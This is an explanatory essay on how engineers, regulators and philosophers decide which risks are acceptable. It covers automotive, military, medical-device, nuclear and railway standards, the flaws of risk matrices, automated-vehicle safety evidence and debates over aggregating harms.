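ISO 26262 is the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508. Engineers score each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3). Exposure is how often drivers are in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, and a higher controllability score means that drivers would find it harder to prevent the harm. Engineers add the scores to get an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Lower totals are rated QM, for "quality management".

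| Fault | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering locks at motorway speed, causing a fatal crash | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| Touchscreen slowly overheats and lightly burns a finger | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | QM |
| Touchscreen suddenly overheats and lightly burns a finger | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | ASIL B |
| Trailer sways and could cause a fatal crash, but almost any driver could correct it | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | QM |

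For the slowly overheating screen, the carmaker can rely on its ordinary quality controls, without the extra safety measures that an ASIL requires, but it still has to do the analysis that justifies the rating. If the screen heats up too suddenly for the driver to pull away from it, the same light burn gets ASIL B, a stricter rating than the potentially fatal trailer fault gets.

The scores can be hard to assign. An exposure score of 2 is for situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and 3 is for those an average driver meets once a month or more. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, asks where a situation that arises six times a year belongs. The choice can matter to the manufacturer because, by Krisper's account, moving a product from ASIL D to ASIL C halves the development effort.

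### Who may accept a military risk

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, defines an acceptable risk as one that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. A named official therefore decides whether to accept a risk, and the severity and probability of the harm determine which official.

The standard has four severity categories. A catastrophic mishap could cause a death, permanent total disability, irreversible environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital. A marginal one could injure someone badly enough that they miss a day of work, and a negligible one could cause a less serious injury. Engineers combine the category with a probability level to find the level of risk.

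| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A presentation published by the National Defense Industrial Association quotes the Pentagon's rule on who may accept a risk. The programme manager may accept Low and Medium risks. Only a programme executive officer, who is more senior, may accept a Serious risk, and only the acquisition executive of the military service or agency may accept a High risk. A representative of the equipment's users must formally agree before a Serious or High risk is accepted. All of this must happen before anyone is exposed to the hazard.

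A frequent scratch and an improbable death are both Medium risks, so the same programme manager may sign to accept either. Before that, engineers should always try to eliminate the hazard or, if that is impossible, reduce the risk to the lowest acceptable level that cost, schedule and performance allow. They should consider a safer design first, then protective devices, then warnings, and finally signs, training and protective clothing. For critical and catastrophic hazards, they should avoid relying on that last group alone.

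Acceptance is also provisional. If accidents or complaints later show that a risk is higher than the programme's estimate, an official has to accept the revised risk.

### Medical devices and "as far as possible"

The 2019 edition of ISO 14971, the international standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable but does not specify any acceptable levels (SIST, Slovenia's standards body, 2020). A single limit would be hard to write for both heart valves and sticking plasters, but this arrangement lets a company that wants to sell a device decide how much risk patients should bear.

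European law gave manufacturers less freedom. In 2012 the European standards organisation issued its own edition of ISO 14971. BSI's *BS EN ISO 14971:2012 Medical devices* (2012) explains that this edition left the main text unchanged but revised the annexes relating it to EU law. The annexes listed several points where a manufacturer could follow the standard and still break the law. According to a summary that LRQA, a certification company, wrote for its clients, manufacturers had to take even negligible risks into account and reduce all risks as far as possible, regardless of their own criteria.

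According to the Johner Institut's German guide to the changes, *ISO 14971:2012 (Anhang ZA)*, a manufacturer now had to reduce every risk, however small, and could then accept the remaining risk if it fell below a threshold. The guide adds that economic considerations, which count under ALARP, could no longer play a role.

Taken literally, a requirement to reduce risk "as far as possible" has no end point, because engineers can nearly always add another safeguard. Team-NB (2017), an association of the organisations that assess medical devices for the European market, warned that a strict reading would leave manufacturers unsure when to stop and could deprive patients of safe and affordable devices.

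Under EU device law, reducing risks "as far as possible" now means reducing them as far as possible without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. Suppose the adhesive on a glucose sensor gives one user in 10,000 a mild rash. That the rash is minor and rare isn't enough to justify keeping the adhesive. If a gentler adhesive works equally well, the manufacturer should use it. But if the gentler one lets the sensor fall off, so that users miss a dangerous drop in blood sugar, the manufacturer should keep the original.

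### Cox's critique of risk matrices

Many organisations use risk matrices like the Pentagon's to decide which hazards to deal with. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that these matrices can rank hazards in the wrong order. Cox measured risk as expected harm (likelihood multiplied by severity), as Caputo and colleagues do for their AI risk tiers.

Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, and a matrix splits each at 0.5. The matrix rates hazards "low" if they are low on both scales, "high" if they are high on both, and "medium" otherwise.

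| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Expected harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.2401 | Low |
| B | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.0255 | Medium |

Hazard A has about nine times the expected harm of hazard B but gets the lower rating. A company that accepted "low" risks and worked on "medium" ones would leave the larger risk in place. A is also less severe than B, so the developer gets a better rating for having a milder hazard, and the rating doesn't show how often that hazard does harm.

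These numbers are close to the boundary, but the problem can be much more general. Suppose the likelihood and severity of every hazard add up to 0.75, so that worse harms are always rarer. Hazards in the low cell then have an expected harm of more than 0.125, while those in the medium cells have 0.125 or less. The matrix therefore misranks every pair of low and medium hazards, and ranking them at random would be more accurate. This is why Cox called matrices "worse than useless" for some sets of hazards.

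This pattern is common in practice because safety work concentrates on making the worst harms rare. Krisper retells an example that Cox based on an older version of the Pentagon's standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both count as frequent, but the small leak is rated Medium because its severity is negligible, while the large one is rated High. Over a week, the small leak spills 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the large one.

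Cox also worked out what a matrix would need to avoid the worst of these errors. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, sets out three conditions for a matrix with green, yellow and red cells:

- Every risk in a red cell must be greater than every risk in a green cell.
- A small increase in likelihood and severity must not take a hazard straight from green to red without passing through yellow.
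- Equal risks should get the same colour, at least where the colour is red or green.

Only one pattern of three colours meets these conditions on a three-by-three grid. The row for the lowest likelihood and the column for the lowest severity must be green, the cell where both are highest must be red, and the other three cells must be yellow. On a four-by-four grid, the lowest row and column are again green, the four cells in the corner where likelihood and severity are highest are red, and the rest are yellow.

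Even this pattern can't rank every pair of hazards correctly. If the three-by-three grid splits each scale into equal thirds, a hazard with a likelihood of 0.33 and a severity of 0.99 is green, with an expected harm of about 0.33. A hazard that scores 0.34 on both scales is yellow, though its expected harm is only about 0.12. Such errors are unavoidable because lines of equal risk are curved and the cells have straight edges.

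Cox's pattern also makes every hazard in the lowest likelihood band green, including a catastrophe. The Pentagon's matrix breaks this pattern by rating an improbable catastrophe as Medium. A designer has a reason to do this if they want to avoid disasters more than the expected harm would suggest. Inconsistent colouring is harder to excuse when it has no such purpose. An article in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reports that most of the oil-industry papers examined had coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells, which meant "unacceptable", representing smaller risks than some yellow ones.

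Practitioners mostly defend matrices as an aid to discussion. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, argues that they keep workshops focused, make priorities somewhat more consistent, and prompt discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. He concedes that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. In a reply to Cox, Talbot also complains that the 2008 paper used a poor example of a severity scale and did not describe the likelihood levels in words. Better scales would help people place hazards consistently but would not straighten the curves.

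A test on real data gives the defenders some support. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, used Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996 to place 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions on a matrix. The more severe infections were generally much rarer, which is the situation Cox warned about, but the matrix still separated low risks from medium risks correctly. The researchers found reversals only after adding invented hazards based on a curve fitted to the data.

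The "low" category included risks that differed by a factor of a thousand. Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them. A team that uses a matrix to choose what to discuss first can correct a bad rating when it looks at the details. If it uses the matrix to decide which hazards to accept, it may never look at the details of a hazard rated green. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows a use between these two, in which the ministry's staff may use a matrix to decide which issues "need not be considered further at this time".

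### When every hazard passes

Risks that each meet aviation's limits can quickly add up. Suppose a manufacturer builds 1,000 aircraft of one type, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, or 75 million hours in all. A catastrophic failure at the limit of one in a billion per hour would probably never happen, because the expected number of occurrences is 0.075. But 100 different failures at that limit would be expected to cause a total of 7.5 catastrophes.

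The British regulators tried to limit the total risk by dividing it in advance among 100 possible failures, which works only if there are no more than 100. With 300 failures at the limit, the total would be three times what they intended. Minor failures are allowed to happen much more often. Just one at its limit of 1 in 1,000 would happen 75,000 times over the life of the same fleet.

Setting a separate limit for each hazard also gives analysts a reason to split hazards up. A failure with a probability of 1 in 100 million per hour is ten times the limit for catastrophic failures. If an analyst lists its 20 equally likely causes separately, each is at half the limit and passes. The FAA guards against this by defining a failure by its effect and counting every combination of faults that could produce that effect. Two failures with different effects still get separate limits.

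Another problem is that weighing each hazard separately against a product's whole benefit counts that benefit once per hazard. Suppose a medical implant has 40 independent hazards, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously injuring a patient in a given year. The manufacturer might reasonably decide that the implant's benefit outweighs any one of them. But the patient receives that benefit once and faces all 40 hazards, with a combined chance of serious injury of about 1 in 250 a year.

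A matrix can't show whether a system's overall risk is acceptable. According to an ISO standard quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, no particular number of low risks can be defined as equivalent to a medium one. A programme manager who has accepted 50 Medium risks one at a time therefore can't use the matrix to decide whether 50 are too many. Someone has to estimate the combined risk or judge the system as a whole, including whether a fix for one hazard has made another worse.

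Since the 2012 edition of ISO 14971, European rules have required manufacturers to compare the overall risks and benefits of every medical device, even when all its hazards fall in the green (acceptable) area of the risk matrix. The Johner Institut notes that manufacturers previously read the standard as requiring this comparison only when some hazard fell outside that area.

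## Accepting a hazard because it is no worse than what people already face, 1969 to 2026

After comparing a product's total risk with its total benefit, someone still has to decide how much risk is too much. A common answer is to accept any danger that is no worse than those people already live with.

### Inferring acceptance from accident records

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to measure the risks people already accept. He assumed that accident records revealed which risks Americans had accepted, and that these preferences would last long enough to guide decisions about new technologies such as nuclear power. For each activity, he compared deaths per hour of exposure with a dollar value for the benefit, such as what participants spent on the activity or what it added to their income.

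Starr concluded that people accepted risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones. The acceptable risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so people might accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He suggested that people judged other risks against the risk of dying from disease.

Starr attached caveats to these results, but other writers began to treat them as laws of behaviour. In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) refitted his data and got very different numbers. Risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and roughly the sixth power for involuntary ones, so doubling the benefit went with about 3.5 times the risk in the first case and about 64 times in the second. The two fitted lines crossed, so there was no constant ratio of 1,000 between voluntary and involuntary risk.

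Starr based his line for involuntary risks on only four points: driving, commercial flying, electric power and natural disasters. He assigned no benefit to natural disasters, so the position of that point was arbitrary. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gave about $100. Part of Starr's evidence that accepted risk rises with the third power of benefit came from miners' wages. When Otway and Cohen subtracted the $2 an hour that miners would have earned for safe work, that relationship became a straight line.

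The main difficulty would have remained even with better data. People may put up with a risk without approving of it, because they know little about it or have no affordable way to avoid it. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and three colleagues tested Starr's assumption by asking people directly. Their participants were 76 members of the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic group, and members' husbands. Some rated the benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, and others rated the risk of dying from them. Everyone then judged whether each risk was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be. The instructions defined an acceptable risk as one where more safety would not be worth the cost.

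*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) reports that in the original survey, half of the judgements were that the activity should be safer, and only 40% were that its risk was about right. When Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the survey online in 2013 with 75 Americans, the share of "should be safer" judgements was down to 26%, perhaps because many of the activities had become less dangerous, or because the new sample was more diverse. If people judge existing risks to be too high a quarter to half of the time, matching an existing risk is weak evidence that a new one is acceptable.

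The 1978 participants would accept somewhat more risk from activities they considered more beneficial, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.42 in the two groups. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no such relationship, and no significant link between how risky people thought an activity was and how much safer they wanted it to be. The table gives some of their averages. The benefit column comes from participants who rated benefit, and the other columns come from those who rated risk. Participants gave the item they considered least risky or least beneficial a 10, the lowest score on each scale.

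| Activity | Perceived benefit | Perceived risk | How many times safer it should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food colouring | 17 | 17 | 3.0 |
| Vaccinations | 70 | 20 | 1.6 |
| Motor vehicles | 60 | 50 | 7.9 |
| Nuclear power | 58 | 64 | 2.5 |
| Handguns | 26 | 77 | 1.1 |

Participants wanted food colouring to be three times safer, even though it tied for the lowest perceived risk. They rated handguns the most dangerous item but on average wanted almost no change in their safety. The sample was small and participants often disagreed, so the exact multiples mean little, but ranking the items by perceived risk would clearly have been a poor guide to which risks people accepted.

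The 1978 team also asked participants to rate each risk on nine characteristics, including whether people took it voluntarily, whether they could control it and whether it killed many at once. Two dimensions explained most of the variation in the ratings. One was dread, which was associated with catastrophic and fatal outcomes, and the other was how new or poorly understood the risk seemed.

*Rating the Risks* used the same 30 items to compare the public's risk ratings with those of experts. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year. Lay ratings followed that number only moderately, but the researchers could predict them almost perfectly by combining ratings of dread and lethality with people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of the scale for every characteristic. Almost 40%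 of respondents thought it would kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, whereas an official study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 early deaths.

Some of this disagreement was factual, and better evidence about reactor accidents could in principle have settled that part. But a comparison of death rates doesn't show whether the victims chose the risk or could have done anything to avoid it, and people who agree on the number of deaths may still reasonably care about that.

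### The American nuclear safety goals

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out to say how safe a reactor should be. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, follows the drafts to the final statement of 1986. The Commission chose two numerical objectives, both based on risks Americans already faced:

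- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

At the death rates of the time, these come to about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year. The limit HSE uses for its lowest region, 1 in a million, falls between them. The Commission's standard was therefore much stricter than "no worse than what people already face". It wanted the added risk to be so small that a plant's neighbours would have no special reason for concern.

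In 1981 Starr also recommended keeping risks well below existing ones. He proposed an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, about the level of the routine risks people normally accept, but advised engineers to aim for about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. The wide gap between the limit and the target allowed for errors in the estimates.

Under the final policy, the risk to society from nuclear power should also be "comparable to or less than" the risk from other viable ways of generating electricity. The Commission's advisory committee had tried to quantify this comparison in 1980. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly a year's output from a large power station. For a nuclear plant producing the same amount, it proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than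 two.

The 1986 objectives did not include a limit of this kind. The advisory committee pointed out that the cancer objective limits individual risk. A plant that exposed each neighbour to a risk of 1 in 500,000 a year would meet the objective whether it had 10,000 neighbours, with an average of 0.02 deaths a year, or a million, with an average of 2. Whether a plant meets the objective also depends on the area over which the risk is averaged. Earlier drafts averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, which would have diluted the much higher exposure of people close to the plant.

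The committee also supported a rule that no single major issue or type of accident should account for more than about 10% of any objective. This makes it less likely that hazards that are each acceptable alone will together exceed the objective.

In its 1982 draft, the Commission said that risks to society should also be "as low as reasonably achievable", the American counterpart of ALARP. It dropped those words in 1983 and restricted its cost-benefit test to plants that missed an objective. The goals therefore did not require a plant that met them to look for cheap improvements, although it still had to obey the ordinary safety regulations. The Commission would not license a reactor on the comparison alone, and said in 1990 that the risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as a licensing standard. The phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" remained in the separate rules on radiation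 doses, but in July 2026 the Commission proposed removing it there too, according to the lawyers Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026).

### Railway rules

The 1999 edition of the railway safety standard EN 50126 described two comparative rules that European railway engineers have used, alongside ALARP. France's rule, GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good"), requires a new transport system's total risk to be no higher than that of an equivalent existing system.

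Suppose an old metro line averages three deaths a year from collisions and two from falls between the platform and the train. A driverless replacement would average 0.5 deaths from collisions and three from falls. The total would drop from 5 to 3.5, so the new line would pass under GAMAB even though more people would die from falls. ALARP would also require the operator to install platform doors unless their cost was grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit, which GAMAB does not require once the total is low enough.

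Germany's rule starts from minimum endogenous mortality. This is the rate at which technology, including transport, machines and sport, kills people in the age group least likely to die, which is children aged 5 to 15. The standard puts it at 2 in 10,000 a year. It assumes that each person is exposed to about 20 technical systems and gives each system an equal share:

2/10,000 ÷ 20 = 1/100,000 deaths per person per year

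The rule also allows one serious injury per 10,000 people a year and one light injury per 1,000. It therefore limits even light injuries, though it allows 100 times as many of them as deaths. Like the British calculation for Concorde, the rule depends on a guess about how many shares to divide the total into. The limit should also fall as childhood becomes safer, but engineers still usually quote the original figure.

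IEC 31010, an international guide to choosing risk assessment techniques, extends the French idea of offsetting one risk against another beyond railways, under the principle of "globally at least equivalent". Offsetting makes sense for the driverless metro, where a single design raises one risk and lowers another, but a chemical firm can't justify neglecting its reactor by making its warehouse safer.

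The principle also needs a common scale for comparing injuries with deaths. In European railway statistics, a serious injury counts as a tenth of a death. On that scale, a change that prevented one death and caused nine serious injuries would be an improvement, though the injured people might disagree, particularly if they were not in danger before.

### How a chain of comparisons can drift

GAMAB should stop safety from getting worse, since each new system has to match the measured risk of an old one. This protection is much weaker when a manufacturer only has to show that a new product resembles its predecessor.

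Since 1976 the FDA has cleared most medical devices that need its review under a section of the law called 510(k). The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions or make the device less safe or effective than the predicate. Once cleared, the device can serve as the predicate for a later one.

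Devices already on sale in 1976 could start such a chain, although the FDA had never systematically checked their safety. The Supreme Court observed in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that the process focused on equivalence, not safety.

Small differences can also accumulate. Suppose each new version of an implant fails 5% more often than its predicate, a difference too small for a modest study to detect. After ten generations the failure rate has risen by 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), even though each device passed as equivalent to its predicate. Risk can drift upward in the same way when an AI developer compares each new model only with its rivals' latest releases.

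The ASR XL hip implant shows what can go wrong. Made by DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, it paired a large metal ball with a metal socket. The FDA cleared it without requiring a clinical trial. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its predicates back more than five decades and found dozens of earlier devices, including early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because too many failed.

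Metal rubbing against metal in the ASR could release particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. In the joint registry for England and Wales, about 13% of ASR XL implants had needed replacement within five years. The ASR's resemblance to an earlier device was a poor substitute for evidence about how patients fared, and the earlier devices' own record gave reason for concern.

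In 2011 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that the 510(k) process could not establish that a device was safe and effective, and recommended replacing it. The FDA kept the process, which lets manufacturers make modest improvements without a long trial for each one. But since 2016 the agency has required makers of metal-on-metal total hip replacements to provide direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

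### Automated vehicles and the human driver

In automated vehicles, an AI system replaces a human driver, so comparing the two means comparing real alternatives. Regulators can also draw on a large body of accident statistics, but they still have to decide which human driver to use as the baseline and how much evidence to demand.

In 2017, a German government ethics commission proposed that authorities license automated driving only if it promises at least to reduce harm compared with human driving, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. If that balance is clearly positive, risks that engineers cannot remove need not prevent licensing. The commission also wanted harm reduced until it was prevented completely, so manufacturers would still be expected to reduce harm after their systems passed the comparison.

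Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that roads in Great Britain are safer with these vehicles than they would be without them. A careful and competent driver is a stricter baseline than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones.

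#### How much driving would prove it

Kalra and Paddock calculated the necessary mileage in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If automated cars had the same rate, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles would be:

e^(−1.09 × n/100,000,000)

A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to do this. To show that the fleet was 20% safer, the same cars would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years.

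Waymo's taxis had travelled 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025 and reached 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US road death rate since 2014 at between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles. At those rates, human drivers would have been involved in about two deaths over 170.7 million miles, but an equally dangerous fleet would still have had a 9% to 15% chance of being involved in none. The national rate also covers rural roads and motorways, while Waymo's taxis have driven mostly in cities.

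Injuries and minor crashes are far more common than deaths, so comparing their rates takes much less driving. The following results all compare Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates.

| Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Crashes reported to the police | 55% |
| 7.1 million | Crashes with a reported injury | 80% |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims for property damage | 88% |
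| 25.3 million | Insurance claims for bodily injury | 92% |
| 56.7 million | Crashes that injured a pedestrian | 92% |
| 56.7 million | Crashes that injured a cyclist | 82% |

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for or with Waymo, published the comparisons covering 7.1 and 56.7 million miles in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. In the smaller study, Waymo's cars had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers had 2.8. For crashes reported to the police, the rates were 2.1 and 4.68. In the larger study, the biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

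These reductions are too large to be due to chance, but they depend on comparable crash records for driverless cars and human drivers. Companies have to report even slight collisions involving driverless cars, while human drivers often do not report theirs. The Waymo researchers adjusted for this difference, but simpler comparisons do not. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million miles for automated vehicles, only slightly below the 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. But the first figure includes near misses and software faults that no driver would report to the police, and it divides incidents from several places by miles driven only in California.

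Changing the human baseline affects the result less than one might expect. When the insurance researchers compared against only recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were still 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury. But that baseline reflects better cars, not the careful and competent drivers of the British Act.

Waymo's results also don't show whether other companies' cars are safe. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports driverless crashes to the federal government, but it has no mileage data, so it compares only the mix of crash types. That mix can be misleading. If total crashes fell by 80% but rear-end collisions fell by only 50%, rear-end collisions would make up two and a half times their former share, even though there were half as many.

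#### When to release, and how safe the public wants the cars to be

Kalra and Groves argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), another RAND report, that if automated cars only need to be safer than human drivers, it seems wrong to wait until they are nearly perfect. They modelled 500 possible futures for the United States and compared releasing the cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Waiting never produced fewer deaths over the long term, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

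Much of the benefit of early release depends on the assumption that cars improve as they gain experience on the road. That benefit could shrink or disappear if an early series of deaths made people reject the technology, or if a company stopped improving its cars once they were on sale. The argument supports a low safety threshold for release only if someone makes sure that the cars keep improving.

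The public seems to want an improvement in safety of much more than 10%. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from self-driving or human-driven cars. The researchers estimated from the answers that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be equally tolerable. Half of the respondents would find the risk from self-driving cars broadly acceptable only if it were about a hundred times lower than the current risk from traffic.

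Overconfidence may explain part of this. In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan linked the demand for very safe cars to drivers' belief that they are better than average, which would make average safety look like a step down. Most people can't be much better than the typical driver, but someone who never drives after drinking or while using a phone does run a lower risk than average, and would be less safe in a car that only matched the average.

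### Who bears the new harms

A fall in total deaths can hide an increased risk for some people. Suppose that 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians die on a city's roads each year. After automated cars arrive, 40 occupants and 30 pedestrians die each year. Total deaths have dropped from 100 to 70, a positive balance of risks, but walking has become 50% more dangerous. The pedestrians did not choose the technology, and many may never ride in one of the cars.

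The German commission anticipated this problem in its rules, which prohibit those who create the risks of mobility from sacrificing people who are not involved. The rules also forbid manufacturers to program a car to choose between victims by age, sex or other personal features. Philosophers disagree about when lower total harm can justify burdening particular people, but a regulator can at least check whether any group has become worse off.

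Such a check is possible for Waymo because Kusano and colleagues report injury crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists separately, not just a total for all crashes. These crashes fell along with the rest, so there is no sign that Waymo made its passengers safer by putting people outside the car at greater risk.

Some individuals will still suffer harm that a human driver would probably have avoided. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, finding that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

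## Whether many small harms can outweigh a large one, a debate since 1977

Judging a city's roads by total deaths assumes that fewer deaths among car occupants can make up for more among pedestrians. Safety pricing extends this assumption to harms of different sizes, so preventing 200 rashes could be worth more than removing a remote chance of a deadly explosion. Philosophers call adding harms across people "aggregation" and disagree about whether it is legitimate. Most of their examples are artificially simple. Someone can help one person or a group, but not both, and knows exactly what will happen to each.

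### Taurek's coin toss and Parfit's reply

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, rejected aggregation even when the harms are equal. He imagined owning a supply of a drug that six strangers need to survive. One, David, needs all of it, while the other five need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an even chance, though most people would save the five. He would do the same with fifty people in place of the five.

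If the drug belonged to David, he could keep it without wronging anyone. Taurek thought that a third party may do for David what David may do for himself, so nobody has a duty to save the five. He also denied that five deaths are simply worse than one. David could ask, "worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose as much as David would, but nobody would suffer a loss five times as great. Similarly, many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone.

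Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that only the person whose own interests are at stake has permission to favour them. A man may perhaps save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, but Parfit held, against Taurek, that a bystander who could save either without any loss to himself ought to save the life.

Parfit also defended adding up pain. He argued that fifty headaches in one life could be worse than a single migraine, and that fifty people with one headache each suffer about as much in total as one person with fifty, though nobody feels all of it. He also denied that saving the larger group slights David: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

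Cases with unequal harms are harder. Many people would spare one person a day of agony rather than spare any number of people a day of minor pain. Parfit suspected that they want to help whoever is worst off. To test this, he supposed that each of the many had been in agony yesterday, while the one person had only minor pain. If nobody gets help today, the one person will have suffered no more over the two days than any of the others. Since he is not the worst off, wanting to help the worst off is no longer a reason to ignore the numbers. Parfit left open the possibility that the person facing agony has the most urgent claim even if his suffering would not be the worse outcome.

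### Scanlon's transmitter room

T. M. Scanlon defends contractualism in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Under this theory, an act is right if it is allowed by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so nobody can object by adding up the harms to a group.

*Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes Scanlon's best-known example. Equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. His injury won't get worse if he waits, but the match will last another hour. Scanlon would free him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as Jones's. Bertram doubts that most people would agree.

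Scanlon lets the number of people decide between equally serious claims, so a rescuer should save two lives rather than one. But a strict ban on adding up less serious claims would require saving one person from death rather than a million from paralysis.

### Norcross's chain from headaches to death

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argued that enough mild headaches can outweigh a death. His argument rests on three premises:

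1. For every harm short of the worst, there is a worse harm that enough cases of the lesser one can outweigh. These comparisons form a chain from headaches to death.
2. "Better than" is transitive: if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
3. An act is permissible if no alternative has a better outcome.

To use invented numbers, one death might be better than 1,000 mutilations, 1,000 mutilations better than a million broken ankles, a million broken ankles better than 100 million sprained ankles, and 100 million sprained ankles better than 10 billion headaches. If so, the second premise implies that one death is better than 10 billion headaches, and the third implies that it is permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent those headaches.

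Opponents can stop the argument at different points, but each way out has a cost.

| Opponent | What they deny | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who thinks death is special | That any number of mutilations can outweigh a death | One death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe |
| Taurek | That harms to different people add up, so every link in the chain fails | A coin toss between one life and fifty |
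| Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels | That "better than" is transitive | Sometimes every option is worse than some other option |
| Scanlon | That the better outcome decides what is right | One death takes priority over any number of people paralysed |
| Kamm and Voorhoeve | That correct choices between neighbouring harms settle the choice between the two ends | Pairwise choices can go round in a circle |

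Temkin's case against transitivity starts with a very long life that includes two years of torture. He compares it with a life whose pain is slightly milder but lasts twice as long, then repeats the step many times. Each step seems to make the life worse, yet the sequence ends with a mild hangnail lasting more than 32 million years, which most people would choose over the torture. Norcross replied that nobody can imagine such a life well enough to trust that preference. Two years of torture is the same share of 32 million years as 2.6 minutes is of an eighty-year life.

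Giving up transitivity would also leave some decisions without a right answer. In Norcross's example, the driver of a runaway trolley must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. If each outcome is worse than one of the others, every choice is wrong.

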